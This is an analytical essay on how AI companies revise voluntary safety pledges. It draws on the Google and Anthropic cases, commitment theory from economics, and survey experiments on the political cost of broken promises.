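# Amendment procedures for voluntary AI safety pledges

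## Safety pledges that their authors can rewrite

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish *safety pledges*, which are public promises, not required by law, about what they will or will not do to limit severe risks. For example, a company may promise to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, or to hold a model back until certain protections work. The developer writes the pledge, decides what its words mean, and can usually change it.

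Two companies have rewritten well-known AI safety pledges. In February 2025 Google deleted its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, removed its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Both companies had the power to make these changes, and both gave reasons. The changes raise the questions of how much outsiders should trust a pledge that its author can edit, and what amendment rules would let a company fix its mistakes without making the pledge meaningless.

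### What a safety framework contains

Most developers collect their pledges in one document, called a *safety framework*. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The evaluator METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a framework. Nine of the frameworks include conditions for halting the deployment of a model, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve include some policy on updates.

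A typical framework is built on *if-then commitments*. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it must wait if it does not. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's framework, worked through an example in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy a model with this ability only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do these things should not deploy or store the model until it can. In practice, that probably means pausing development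 when the warning signs appear.

Somebody will have to interpret nearly every phrase in that commitment, including "substantial chance", probably under commercial pressure. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, because it would involve making the weapon, so developers rely on easier substitutes such as tests of biology knowledge. Parts of the actual frameworks are even looser. OpenAI pledges not to deploy a model above its "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Under an early version of Google DeepMind's framework, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols" if safeguards were late, so a pause was only one option.

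### Four ways for a pledge to fail

There are four ways a developer can come to release a model that has crossed the threshold when the safeguard is not ready.

The most straightforward way to depart from a pledge is *breach*, in which the developer acts against the text without changing it. Forlini (2026) reported one such allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so.

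In *reinterpretation*, the developer also leaves the text alone but maintains that it never covered the case. Breach and reinterpretation are hard to tell apart when the wording is vague. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and thereby California law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was in compliance and that the relevant wording in its framework was ambiguous. The two sides disagree about what the framework means, so rereading it cannot settle the dispute.

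A developer may instead use an *escape clause*, which lets it depart from the pledge in stated circumstances without amending it. Anthropic's first framework had one for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version widened it to cover a rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this clause sat in a footnote and made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle. A *conditional pledge* binds only if others, usually competitors, do something comparable. Many readers had thought Anthropic's pledge was unconditional.

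The last route is *amendment*. The developer changes the text and then releases the model in full compliance with the new version.

### Learning or backsliding

Amendment is the hardest of these to judge. An observer who suspects a breach can compare the company's conduct with the text, but after an amendment the old text no longer applies. A *weakening* narrows, softens or removes a commitment, and a *strengthening* does the opposite. Some weakenings are improvements. For example, a company should drop a promise to run a test if the test turns out to measure nothing. But a company can make the same deletion because it finds the promise burdensome, so the direction of a change is not enough to judge it by.

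Google's deletion shows that outsiders may have little information about how a pledge can change. The pledge followed a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google published seven principles, which it called "concrete standards", and a list of applications it would not pursue. The list ruled out weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google's only statement about future changes was that it had "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

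On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list from its AI Principles. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) used screenshots of the old page to show what was missing. When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Google spokesperson sent a blog post, *Responsible AI*, which gives broad reasons for new principles: AI had become a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies had written their own principles, and democracies should lead in a global competition. The post never mentions the deleted list, though it itemises what Google was adding to its Frontier Safety Framework that day, including a section on AI systems that might deliberately undermine human control. Readers needed press coverage or an old copy of the page to learn of the deletion. The 2018 announcement stayed online, and Gizmodo found a new line at the top of it: "We've made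 updates to our AI Principles".

A year later Google (2026) described the rewrite as reflecting its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". The explanation that Google changed its pledge because it had learned more has some merit. A ban drafted around a technology's principal purpose fits a general-purpose model badly, and Google still commits to staying consistent with international law and human rights. However, NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the surviving reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came just weeks into a new US presidency.

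In spring 2026, Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The agreement says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Turner, a researcher who resigned over the deal, reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, insisted the principles "haven't changed".

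The contract is weaker evidence of backsliding than it looks, because a company that had honestly changed its mind about military work would also have signed it. Google's silence about the list is stronger evidence, because if the company had learned something about its weapons pledge in seven years, it could have written down what it learned.

Anthropic published its reasons, but informed readers still found the change hard to judge. Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, had a "rather negative" view at first but a more positive one after reading the new text closely. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regretted the loss of firm commitments but thought it more honest to withdraw them openly than to break them silently later. That seems right, if incomplete, because an open amendment at least gives critics a date, a text and an argument to challenge.

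### Who relies on a pledge

The *credibility* of a pledge is how likely outsiders think it is that the author will keep it when doing so would hurt the author's interests. A promise to do what a company would have done anyway gives nobody a reason to act differently. Keeping a commitment can hurt a company badly. Only Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" terms, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department was close to finishing the move for its classified work. Anthropic also dropped its pause commitment that year, so credibility is better assessed pledge by pledge than company by company.

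Staff use pledges to decide whether to join, stay or protest. In 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind workers signed a letter against the company's military contracts, and TIME reports that they cited Google's own AI rules. By May 2026 roughly one thousand people had signed a letter against the Pentagon deal, but no weapons clause was still in force for them to cite. Some employees leave. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes BBC interviews with several current and recently resigned employees.

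Customers choose between suppliers partly on such promises. OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's limits, then signed its own Pentagon contract, and some ChatGPT customers boycotted the company in response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

A government that believes a pledge may delay legislation or borrow the pledge's text for its own rules. California, New York and the European Union all drew on voluntary frameworks when they wrote their rules for advanced AI. Rival companies look for commitments they can match and ones they can safely drop. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse to lower their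 own commitments.

A pledge can affect the revenue investors expect, because a company that promises to hold back a finished model until safeguards are ready gives up sales of that model in the meantime. Where the law requires a developer to follow its published framework, departing from it can also bring penalties. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, Nolan said these could reach millions of dollars.

### Why a ban on amendment would not work

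If amendments are so hard to judge, a company might promise never to amend its pledge. The best argument for this is that every departure from the pledge would then be a breach, and breaches are easier to see.

Safety pledges can go out of date quickly because AI changes so fast. When Anthropic wrote its first framework in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions on their own. Anthropic's models had also come to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Anthropic had reached version 3.3 of its policy by 26 May 2026, three months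 after version 3.0. Statutes have the same problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI asking the state to extend its AI safety law to models still in training, after incidents in July 2026 that didn't trigger any disclosure rule.

Making a pledge impossible to amend would prevent a company from strengthening it as well as weakening it. It would also push a company that was struggling to keep the pledge towards other ways of escaping it. Williams and Freund describe a mild version of this under Anthropic's old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force a very expensive response, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. That incentive grows if the company cannot revise the pledge. So does the temptation to word the pledge vaguely in the first place, which makes breaches harder to see.

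### What an amendment clause has to settle

Alternatively, a pledge can regulate changes through an *amendment clause*, which sets out who may change the pledge, how, how fast and how publicly. Drafters of the clause have six questions to settle, and Google settled none of them in its 2018 principles.

1. **Who may propose a change?** The answer might be the chief executive, a safety officer, the board, or the team whose product the pledge is delaying.
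2. **Who must approve it?** *Outside approval* means that a change needs the consent of a person or body the author does not control. A board committee that the chief executive can replace would not count.
3. **How long does it take?** A *notice period* is the time that must pass between announcing a change and its taking effect. A *survival clause* works from the other end, keeping old obligations in force for a time after the author has withdrawn from them, so that a company cannot drop a safeguard and release the model it was blocking on the same day.
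4. **What does the company publish?** It can issue a *changelog*, a list of what changed between versions, or a *redline*, a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked. Anthropic posts redlines beside the versions of its policy. The *silent revision rate* measures how far a company's own account falls short: it is the share of material changes to commitments that the account does not identify. If a developer makes ten such changes and its announcement covers seven, the rate is 30 percent. Google's deletion would count as silent, although Google did announce an update. The problem is wider than one company, going by Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which reported a third-party review that found leading developers had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols.
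5. **Is weakening harder than strengthening?** Making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules is called *entrenchment*. A company could entrench its pledges in one direction only, with a long notice period for weakenings and none for strengthenings. Somebody then has to decide which is which, and a revision that swaps one safeguard for another may be both.
6. **How can the clause itself change?** Suppose a company must give ninety days' notice before weakening a pledge, but may edit the notice rule whenever it likes. It can cut the ninety days to zero on Monday and weaken the pledge on Tuesday without breaking any rule. *Self-entrenchment* closes that gap by making the amendment clause as hard to change as the rules it protects.

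## What theory says about binding oneself while staying able to adapt

Long before AI companies made safety pledges, economists and political scientists were studying promises that the promiser can rewrite. Their usual example is a government that promises low inflation but keeps the power to print money. Their theory explains why even a sincere promiser may break its word, and gives a rough way to work out how hard a promise should be to change.

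### Why a sincere promise can fail

*Time inconsistency* arises when the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will build no dams or levees. People would live elsewhere if they believed this, but they can see that once the houses are standing, the government will do better to protect them than to let them flood. So they build, and the government pays for the levees, which is the outcome it wanted to avoid, even though each decision was sensible at the time.

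Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment equals its natural rate plus λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation), where λ is a positive constant. A government can therefore reduce unemployment only by producing more inflation than people expect. Workers and firms know this and expect the inflation, so the country ends up with high inflation and the same unemployment it would have had with stable prices. The policymakers go wrong by choosing, each time, whatever is best from that point on, and Kydland and Prescott stress that they are not "stupid or evil".

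A safety pledge has the same timing problem. The company gets much of the benefit early, when people join because of the pledge and legislators hold off on regulation, but the burden comes later, when it has to hold back a finished model because a safeguard isn't ready. By then the company already has the staff and the goodwill, so dropping the pledge may look like its best choice. Outsiders who expect this will trust the pledge less from the start, even if the company is sincere.

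This gives one way to tell learning from backsliding. A time-inconsistent reversal is predictable when the promise is made. Anyone who reads a pledge to hold back unsafe models knows that doing so will reduce sales, so lost sales are a poor reason to weaken the pledge unless they are far larger than anyone could have foreseen. Discovering that the test measures nothing is a better reason, because nobody knew that when the company made the promise.

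Kydland and Prescott end with a proposal that closely resembles an amendment clause. They argue that rules should be simple enough that a departure is obvious, and that changing them should be slow and difficult except in emergencies. For instance, Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. Kydland and Prescott didn't model this delay, so their paper supports slow amendment in general but offers little guidance on how long a notice period should be.

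### Giving up one's own options

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain strength by losing options. A buyer who cannot pay more than a certain price has an advantage over one who merely says so. Elster (1994), in *Constitutional Courts and Central Banks*, applies the idea to Argentina, which barred its central bank from financing government deficits. Ministers have little reason to pressure a bank that cannot give them what they want. Similarly, a chief executive who has no authority to waive a safety test can tell an impatient investor so, and the investor then has to persuade someone else.

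The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle drew a related distinction in 1991. A commitment has *motivational* credibility if the author will still want to keep it later. It has *imperative* credibility if the author will have no choice, because someone else can enforce it or controls the decision. A company that tests its models because its customers insist on it has a motivational commitment, which will last as long as the customers care. If the company cannot release a model without the signature of a body it doesn't control, its commitment is closer to imperative. Most safety pledges today are motivational, since their authors can rewrite them. Requiring outside approval for amendments moves a pledge somewhat closer to imperative, provided that the company cannot rewrite that requirement on its own. Self-entrenchment is meant to prevent such a rewrite.

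However, removing discretion has a drawback. Cowen, Glazer and Zajc (2000) point out that discretion can make policy more predictable in the long run because it reveals information about the people who have it. Outsiders learn much more about a company that keeps an expensive pledge it could have dropped than about one that had no choice.

Whoever makes a promise can also attach costs to it to make it more believable. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways national leaders do this. A leader *sinks costs* by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. A leader *ties hands* by arranging to suffer later if they don't carry out the threat or promise, usually because a domestic audience will punish the retreat. Sunk costs show how much the leader cares but don't change the later temptation to back down, because the money is gone either way. Tying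 hands reduces that temptation because backing down would bring punishment.

An AI company that spends heavily on research into safeguards sinks a cost, and one that publishes a pledge its staff and regulators will hold against it ties its hands. Some actions do both. Slantchev (2005) observes in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation costs money regardless of the outcome and also makes a threat easier to carry out, because it improves the chances of winning a war. Building a safeguard before any model needs it works similarly, since the company pays early and shortens the delay that would later tempt it to drop the pledge. In Fearon's models leaders never bluff, but Slantchev finds that bluffing becomes possible once a single action has both effects, so outsiders cannot take early spending as proof of sincerity.

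### A rule with a price for overriding it

Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model describes a middle way between a rule that its author can drop at will and one that nobody can change. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker will do too little about unemployment in a severe recession. The government therefore keeps the power to override the banker, but attaches a penalty to using it.

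In ordinary times, an override isn't worth the penalty to the government, and the banker does as she sees fit. After a large shock, she can tell that the government would be willing to override her, so she gives way just far enough to make an override not worthwhile. The government therefore never uses its power, although the power shapes policy whenever the shock is big enough. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, summarise the result: if the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the penalty for an override, the arrangement beats appointing either a banker who shares society's preferences or a stricter one who cannot be overridden.

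The same thing could happen inside an AI company. Suppose that a safety committee controls a pledge, and that executives would lose 6 by overriding the committee but 8 by keeping the pledge in full. The committee might permit a limited release that reduces the executives' loss to 6, leaving them no reason to override it. The company could then report truthfully that it had never overridden its safety committee, even if the committee had repeatedly relaxed the pledge. Anyone monitoring the company would need to see the committee's decisions as well as the overrides.

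Mihov and Sibert object to the model because no real government can set a banker's preferences and the penalty for an override exactly, and because the conditions for an override are hard to define. The UK Treasury, for example, may instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", but an opportunistic government could claim such circumstances whenever it liked. Mihov and Sibert propose a committee whose members serve overlapping terms and vote publicly. In their model, a new member who is privately soft on inflation often votes like a strict one to build a reputation, but stops doing so when a shock is large enough. The committee is therefore strict in normal times and flexible in a crisis, without anyone having to define a crisis.

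In practice, an audience usually imposes the penalty for overriding a commitment. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003) compares two audiences. Voters can remove a government, but most of them cannot tell a justified departure from an unjustified one, so they may punish both. Specialists such as bankers, wage negotiators and academic economists have less power but can follow an explanation. Germany's Bundesbank announced a monetary target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it, but it explained each miss to the specialists who watched it, and its reputation did not suffer. Lohmann concludes that a good audience punishes bad excuses and accepts good ones, and that an institution often needs several audiences to get both power and expertise. For a safety pledge, this is a reason to publish the redline and the full technical reasons for a change. A press release may reach more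 people, but few of them could judge whether the change was justified.

### How high should the price be?

A small example shows the effect a price can have. Suppose that keeping a pledge will cost the company that made it an amount c, and that dropping it will harm other people by 6. When the company makes the pledge, nobody knows c, but it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The company later learns c and decides whether to keep the pledge. The aim is to minimise the total expected loss, counting the company's losses and everyone else's equally.

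The ideal is to keep the pledge when c is below 6 and drop it when c is above 6. Each amendment rule can be judged by how close it comes to this.

With *free amendment*, the author always drops the pledge, because keeping it leaves the author worse off and dropping it carries no penalty. Other people lose 6 every time, so their expected loss is 6.

With *no amendment*, the author always keeps the pledge. The average value of c is 5, so the expected loss is 5.

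With *an amendment price of 6, paid as a transfer*, the author pays 6 to someone else, such as the people harmed, whenever it drops the pledge. It therefore drops the pledge only when c is above 6.

- The author keeps the pledge with probability 0.6. The average cost in those cases is 3, which contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
- The author drops the pledge with probability 0.4. The harm is 6, which contributes 0.4 × 6 = 2.4.
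- The payment moves money from one party to another, so it adds nothing to the total. The expected loss is 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2, the lowest that any rule can reach here.

With *an amendment price of 6 that is pure waste*, the author behaves the same way, but nobody receives the 6, which might go on pointless paperwork. This adds 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 to the expected loss, raising it to 6.6.

| Rule | Chance the pledge survives | Cost of keeping it | Harm from dropping it | Waste | Total |
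|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free amendment | 0% | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| No amendment | 100% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Price of 6, transferred | 60% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Price of 6, wasted | 60% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 6.6 |

The wasteful procedure is worse than having no procedure at all, and adjusting the price doesn't change that. For a wasted price p between 0 and 10, the expected loss is 6 + 0.4p − p²/20. The loss is above 6 for every price between 0 and 8, and it falls to 5 only at a price of 10, where the author never amends and the rule is a ban.

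A good procedure therefore has to sort good reasons from bad ones, and penalizing change is only one way to do that. Another is to have a reviewer approve or refuse each amendment without imposing a penalty. A perfect reviewer would approve only amendments with c above 6, for an expected loss of 4.2. If the reviewer wrongly refuses good amendments and wrongly approves bad ones at the same rate e, the expected loss is 4.2 + 2.6e. This is lower than the loss under a ban as long as e is below about 0.31, so a reviewer who is wrong three times in ten is still better than a ban. Lohmann's expert audience works similarly. If it punishes the author only for dropping the pledge when c is below 6, the threat deters every bad amendment and the audience never has to carry it out, so even a wasteful form of punishment adds no loss.

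The result about waste depends on the assumption that c is spread evenly. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* shows, in a related model, that the best contract can include "money-burning", a penalty that benefits nobody. Suppose that c, the loss from keeping the pledge, is 1 nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise. Free amendment still gives an average loss of 6, and a ban now gives 0.9 + 10 = 10.9. A wasteful penalty of 2 deters amendment when c is 1 but not when it is 100, so the average loss is 0.9 + 0.1 × (6 + 2) = 1.7. Tedious paperwork is therefore a reasonable safeguard if good reasons for change are rare and overwhelming, but a bad one if reasons range gradually from poor to good, which is probably the more common situation for an AI company under commercial pressure.

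The price of changing a pledge also affects whether anyone makes it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that the cost of reneging is a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments. In the example with evenly spread costs, a ban on changes costs the company 5 on average, while a price of 6 costs it 4.2 (1.8 from keeping the pledge and 2.4 in payments). If the trust a pledge brings is worth 4.5 to the company under either rule, it will make the pledge only if it can pay to change it.

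### Fixing a floor and leaving the rest free

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a way to limit discretion without a price, which is hard to collect if nobody can agree on the harm. A person expects to learn later how much they need to spend, but also expects to be tempted to spend too much. A fixed budget would keep them from responding to a real need, but without any limit they would overspend and claim they needed to. They therefore have to choose in advance which options to leave open.

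The best solution always includes a minimum level of saving. Amador and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, this minimum is the only rule needed, and the person can do as they like above it. The minimum prevents the most extreme spending, where temptation does the most damage, and no one has to judge the person's reasons. Its drawback is that it still applies when the person's need to spend is real.

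For a safety pledge, this suggests *bounded discretion*. A company might reserve the right to replace any of its biology tests at any time but commit, as a fixed minimum, never to release a new frontier model without external testing. The amendment clause would then have to protect only that minimum, which would avoid much of the delay that comes from treating every technical detail as a promise. Halac and Yared adapt the model to governments that are biased towards present spending and face persistent shocks. Their version better fits an AI company, because competitive pressure seldom lasts for just one release. They justify leaving some discretion on the grounds that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency. The same reasoning applies to a safety framework, which cannot anticipate every situation a company will face.

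### What a notice period takes away

A notice period works by reducing what a company gains from dropping its pledge. Suppose a company has a finished model that its pledge bars it from releasing. Dropping the pledge would earn it 100 million dollars a month for the three months until competitors have an equivalent model, or 300 million dollars in total.

With a 14-day notice period, the company misses the first 14 of those 90 days. It loses about 16 per cent of the gain, or 47 million dollars, but still makes 253 million, so it will almost certainly go ahead. A 30-day period removes a third of the gain, and a 90-day period removes all of it, because the company cannot release the model until the advantage has disappeared.

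If the pledge instead contains a real mistake that would cost the company 100 million dollars a month for three years, a 90-day notice period removes only 3 of the 36 months of benefit from fixing it, or about 8 per cent. The same delay removes the short-lived temptation entirely, so notice discourages amendments with short-lived motives much more than those with lasting ones. A very short notice period does this badly, because the company loses a modest amount and then makes the change anyway, much as it does when the wasted price discussed above is low. Two weeks' notice is still useful if outsiders use the time to examine the change.

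Some good reasons for changing a pledge are also short-lived. If a company discovers that a required safeguard is itself dangerous, it should not have to wait 90 days to switch it off, which is why Kydland and Prescott made an exception for emergencies. A company that can plan ahead may not be delayed at all. If it knows in January that a model will be ready in April, it can announce in January that it is weakening its pledge. The notice period then helps only by making the change public and giving staff, customers and regulators three months to object.

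Elster's 1994 essay gives delay a limited role for a related reason. He recommends delays to guard against sudden impulses, such as panic or greed in a turbulent moment. For time inconsistency, he suggests writing the policy into a constitution that only a supermajority can amend, or handing the decision to an independent body. A company's interest in selling its products does not fade in 90 days, so if a pledge blocks a permanent source of revenue, a notice period is not enough without outside approval or something similar.

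### Who is binding whom?

The classic image of self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster did much to popularise the image, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he reconsidered whether it fits political constitutions. He had already quoted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip in 1994: "In politics people only try to bind others, not themselves." Constitution-makers bind later generations, who had no say, and often also bind their opponents. One of Elster's examples is the ban on paper money in the American constitution, which he describes as the work of an elite minority protecting itself against the majority. According to *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, scholars now widely accept that the Ulysses story explains little about where democratic constitutions come from.

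The objection partly applies to companies. While the leaders who wrote a pledge are still in charge, they are binding themselves. After a change of chief executive or a sale, the pledge binds people who never made it. There are also factions from the beginning. A safety team may write a pledge mainly to restrain the product team, and a company may promise something it finds easy, hoping regulators will impose it on a rival that finds it hard. In such cases an amendment is often a shift of power between groups rather than one mind learning or giving in to temptation.

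But the objection is serious for a nation because citizens are born under a constitution and cannot easily leave. New executives and investors choose to join a company, and they can read its pledges first. It is also normal for companies to sign leases and loans that outlast the managers who signed them. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* adds that a people cannot make a collective choice until some rule exists for making it. Companies don't have this problem, because company law and their own charters already determine who may decide.

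People relying on a pledge may most want it to bind the company's future leaders, because they have some evidence about the current leaders and none about the next ones. If so, Elster's objection is a much stronger argument against the flattering description of a pledge as self-restraint than against the pledge itself. Companies often lack an equivalent of Ulysses' crew, who refused to untie him when he ordered them to and whom he had no practical way of replacing while tied to the mast. A chief executive who can dismiss the safety committee can replace the people who would refuse. The objection therefore makes outside approval more important, and it is also a reason to ask which group inside the company wanted a given amendment clause.

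The approving body needs some limits too. Elster warns that independent courts and central banks can "run amok" when dogmatic people control them, and he looks for ways to limit their power. Norway has a mild check of this kind, which lets the government instruct the central bank but requires it to do so publicly.

### When a condition makes a pledge more believable

How much a company loses by keeping a safety pledge often depends on what its competitors do, and Anthropic has used an argument of this kind to justify revising its own pledge. Suppose a company that holds back a model loses 2 if its main rival holds back too, and 9 if the rival goes ahead. If it breaks its word, it loses 5 in trust. A company that has promised to hold back whatever the rival does will keep its promise only when the rival holds back too. Outsiders who think the rival is equally likely to do either should therefore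 see a 50 per cent chance that the company keeps its pledge. If the company instead promises to hold back only as long as the rival does, it will always keep its word, and outsiders can believe it completely.

The company behaves the same way with or without the condition, though. It holds back when the rival does and otherwise goes ahead. In this example, the condition makes the pledge more honest but doesn't make anyone safer. If the company lost 10 rather than 5 by breaking its word, it would keep the unconditional pledge whatever the rival did, and adding the condition would reduce protection without any benefit in return.

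Making a pledge conditional on a rival's restraint can make people safer when it changes what the rival does. A rival facing an unconditional pledge can race ahead and enjoy the lead. Under a conditional pledge, racing ahead also releases the first company from its commitment, so the rival's lead will be smaller and may not be worth having. This works only if the rival would rather have both companies hold back than have both race, and if it can check what the first company is doing.

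Outsiders also need to be able to check whether the condition has been met. A promise to hold back "unless competitors are behaving irresponsibly" lets the company that made it judge its competitors, so it is little different from a vague escape clause. A condition that a named outside body can verify, such as whether a rival has released a model above a stated threshold without certain protections, is much harder to abuse. Finally, if every company promises to hold back only once the others have, they can all keep their promises while nobody holds back. Drafters can avoid this by making each pledge take effect once the others have signed matching ones, so that all the obligations begin on the same day.

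## Experiments on how people react when a promise is changed

Lohmann's theory relies on an audience that punishes bad excuses and accepts good ones. Political scientists and economists have tested parts of this idea in controlled experiments, mostly by changing one detail of a story or game and comparing how groups given different versions respond.

### The penalty for going back on one's word

Most of the relevant surveys concern presidents and wars. An *audience cost* is the support that leaders lose at home when they make a public threat and then back down. Historians have trouble observing these costs because a leader who expects a large one will avoid making the threat. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by using invented crises in opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version the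 US president says from the start that the United States will stay out, and in another the president threatens to intervene and then does nothing. The United States stays out in both, so any difference in approval comes from the empty threat, which lowered approval by 16 percentage points. Of the people who disapproved, 72 per cent objected to the president "saying one thing and doing another".

A threat to intervene is a promise to do something, whereas many AI safety pledges are promises not to do something, such as deploy a model or build weapons. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested both kinds in *Backing Out or Backing In?*. They recruited 2,226 people online in the summer of 2014 and gave each person one of six versions of the story at random.

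| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Will intervene | Stayed out | 29% |
| Will intervene | Stayed out after new information | 65% |
| Will intervene | Intervened | 53% |
| Will stay out | Intervened | 41% |
| Will stay out | Intervened after new information | 51% |

A president who threatened to intervene and then backed out scored 22 points lower than one who stayed out all along. A president who promised to stay out and then intervened scored 12 points lower than one who threatened to intervene and did. People disliked both reversals, but they were more forgiving of the broken promise to stay out, which is the closer parallel to a weakened safety pledge.

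Levy and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain the difference. The threat named the condition that would trigger it, so respondents could easily see that the president had broken it. Respondents may have read the promise to stay out as if it included the words "at this time". Nobody has tested this explanation in their data, but if it is right, breaking a vague promise draws less disapproval than breaking a specific one.

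### When giving a reason helps

In a 2012 experiment, Levendusky and Horowitz described a president who backs down after receiving new information that intervening would not serve American interests, and military experts agree. Levy and colleagues report that 39 per cent of respondents approved of this president, against 33 per cent for one who had never made a threat. That difference could be due to chance, but the usual penalty for backing down had disappeared. Levy and colleagues found an even larger effect with the same wording. New information raised approval for backing out from 29 to 65 per cent, well above the 51 per cent for a president who had stayed out all along. It raised approval for breaking a promise to stay out by only 10 points, but the penalty for breaking that promise was smaller, and the increase removed nearly all of it.

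The treatment combined new intelligence with expert agreement, so Levy and colleagues ran a follow-up survey to test them separately. Each reduced the penalty by itself, and the intelligence had a slightly larger effect. The effect doesn't seem to depend on the leader's style. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that a justification based on the national interest reduced the penalty for both Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

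Levy and colleagues also measured credibility by asking whether other countries would believe the president's future threats and promises. Both kinds of reversal raised the share of respondents who thought this unlikely by more than 30 percentage points. When the president broke a promise to stay out, new information restored almost all of the lost approval but only a modest part of the lost credibility. This reaction is sensible, because a good reason for breaking a promise may show that the leader acted well, but it also shows that the leader will break promises when there is good reason to. An AI company that convincingly explains why it weakened a pledge may therefore keep its customers' goodwill but lose some of their trust in its next pledge.

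The presidents in these surveys also had an advantage over companies, because the survey itself stated that the new information existed and that the experts agreed. A company that changes a pledge has to make that case itself, usually while someone else is saying that it made the change for money.

*Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?* (Robison, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments on that question, with 1,816, 1,611 and 1,214 people. In the first, a state legislator votes for a budget change that cuts education spending in the legislator's own district. Respondents thought better of the legislator if they read that the aim was to make school funding fairer across the state, but not if they also read a suggestion that the legislator's campaign donors stood to gain.

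The third experiment used real politicians, and one of its cases resembles an amended pledge. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had moved from supporting gun rights to supporting gun control, and explained that she had learned about the effects of gun violence by meeting victims' families. Her opponents called the change political opportunism. Her explanation improved people's opinion of her when they read it alone, but not when they also read the accusation.

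Robison ran four such tests, counting the third experiment's two senators separately. An unopposed explanation helped in only two of them. Adding the accusation lowered ratings in all four, and in three it left the politician worse off than one who had given no explanation and faced no accusation. In the second experiment, even an accusation from a rival who was trailing the politician in the polls could cancel the effect of the explanation, and one from an economist at a non-partisan organisation did more damage.

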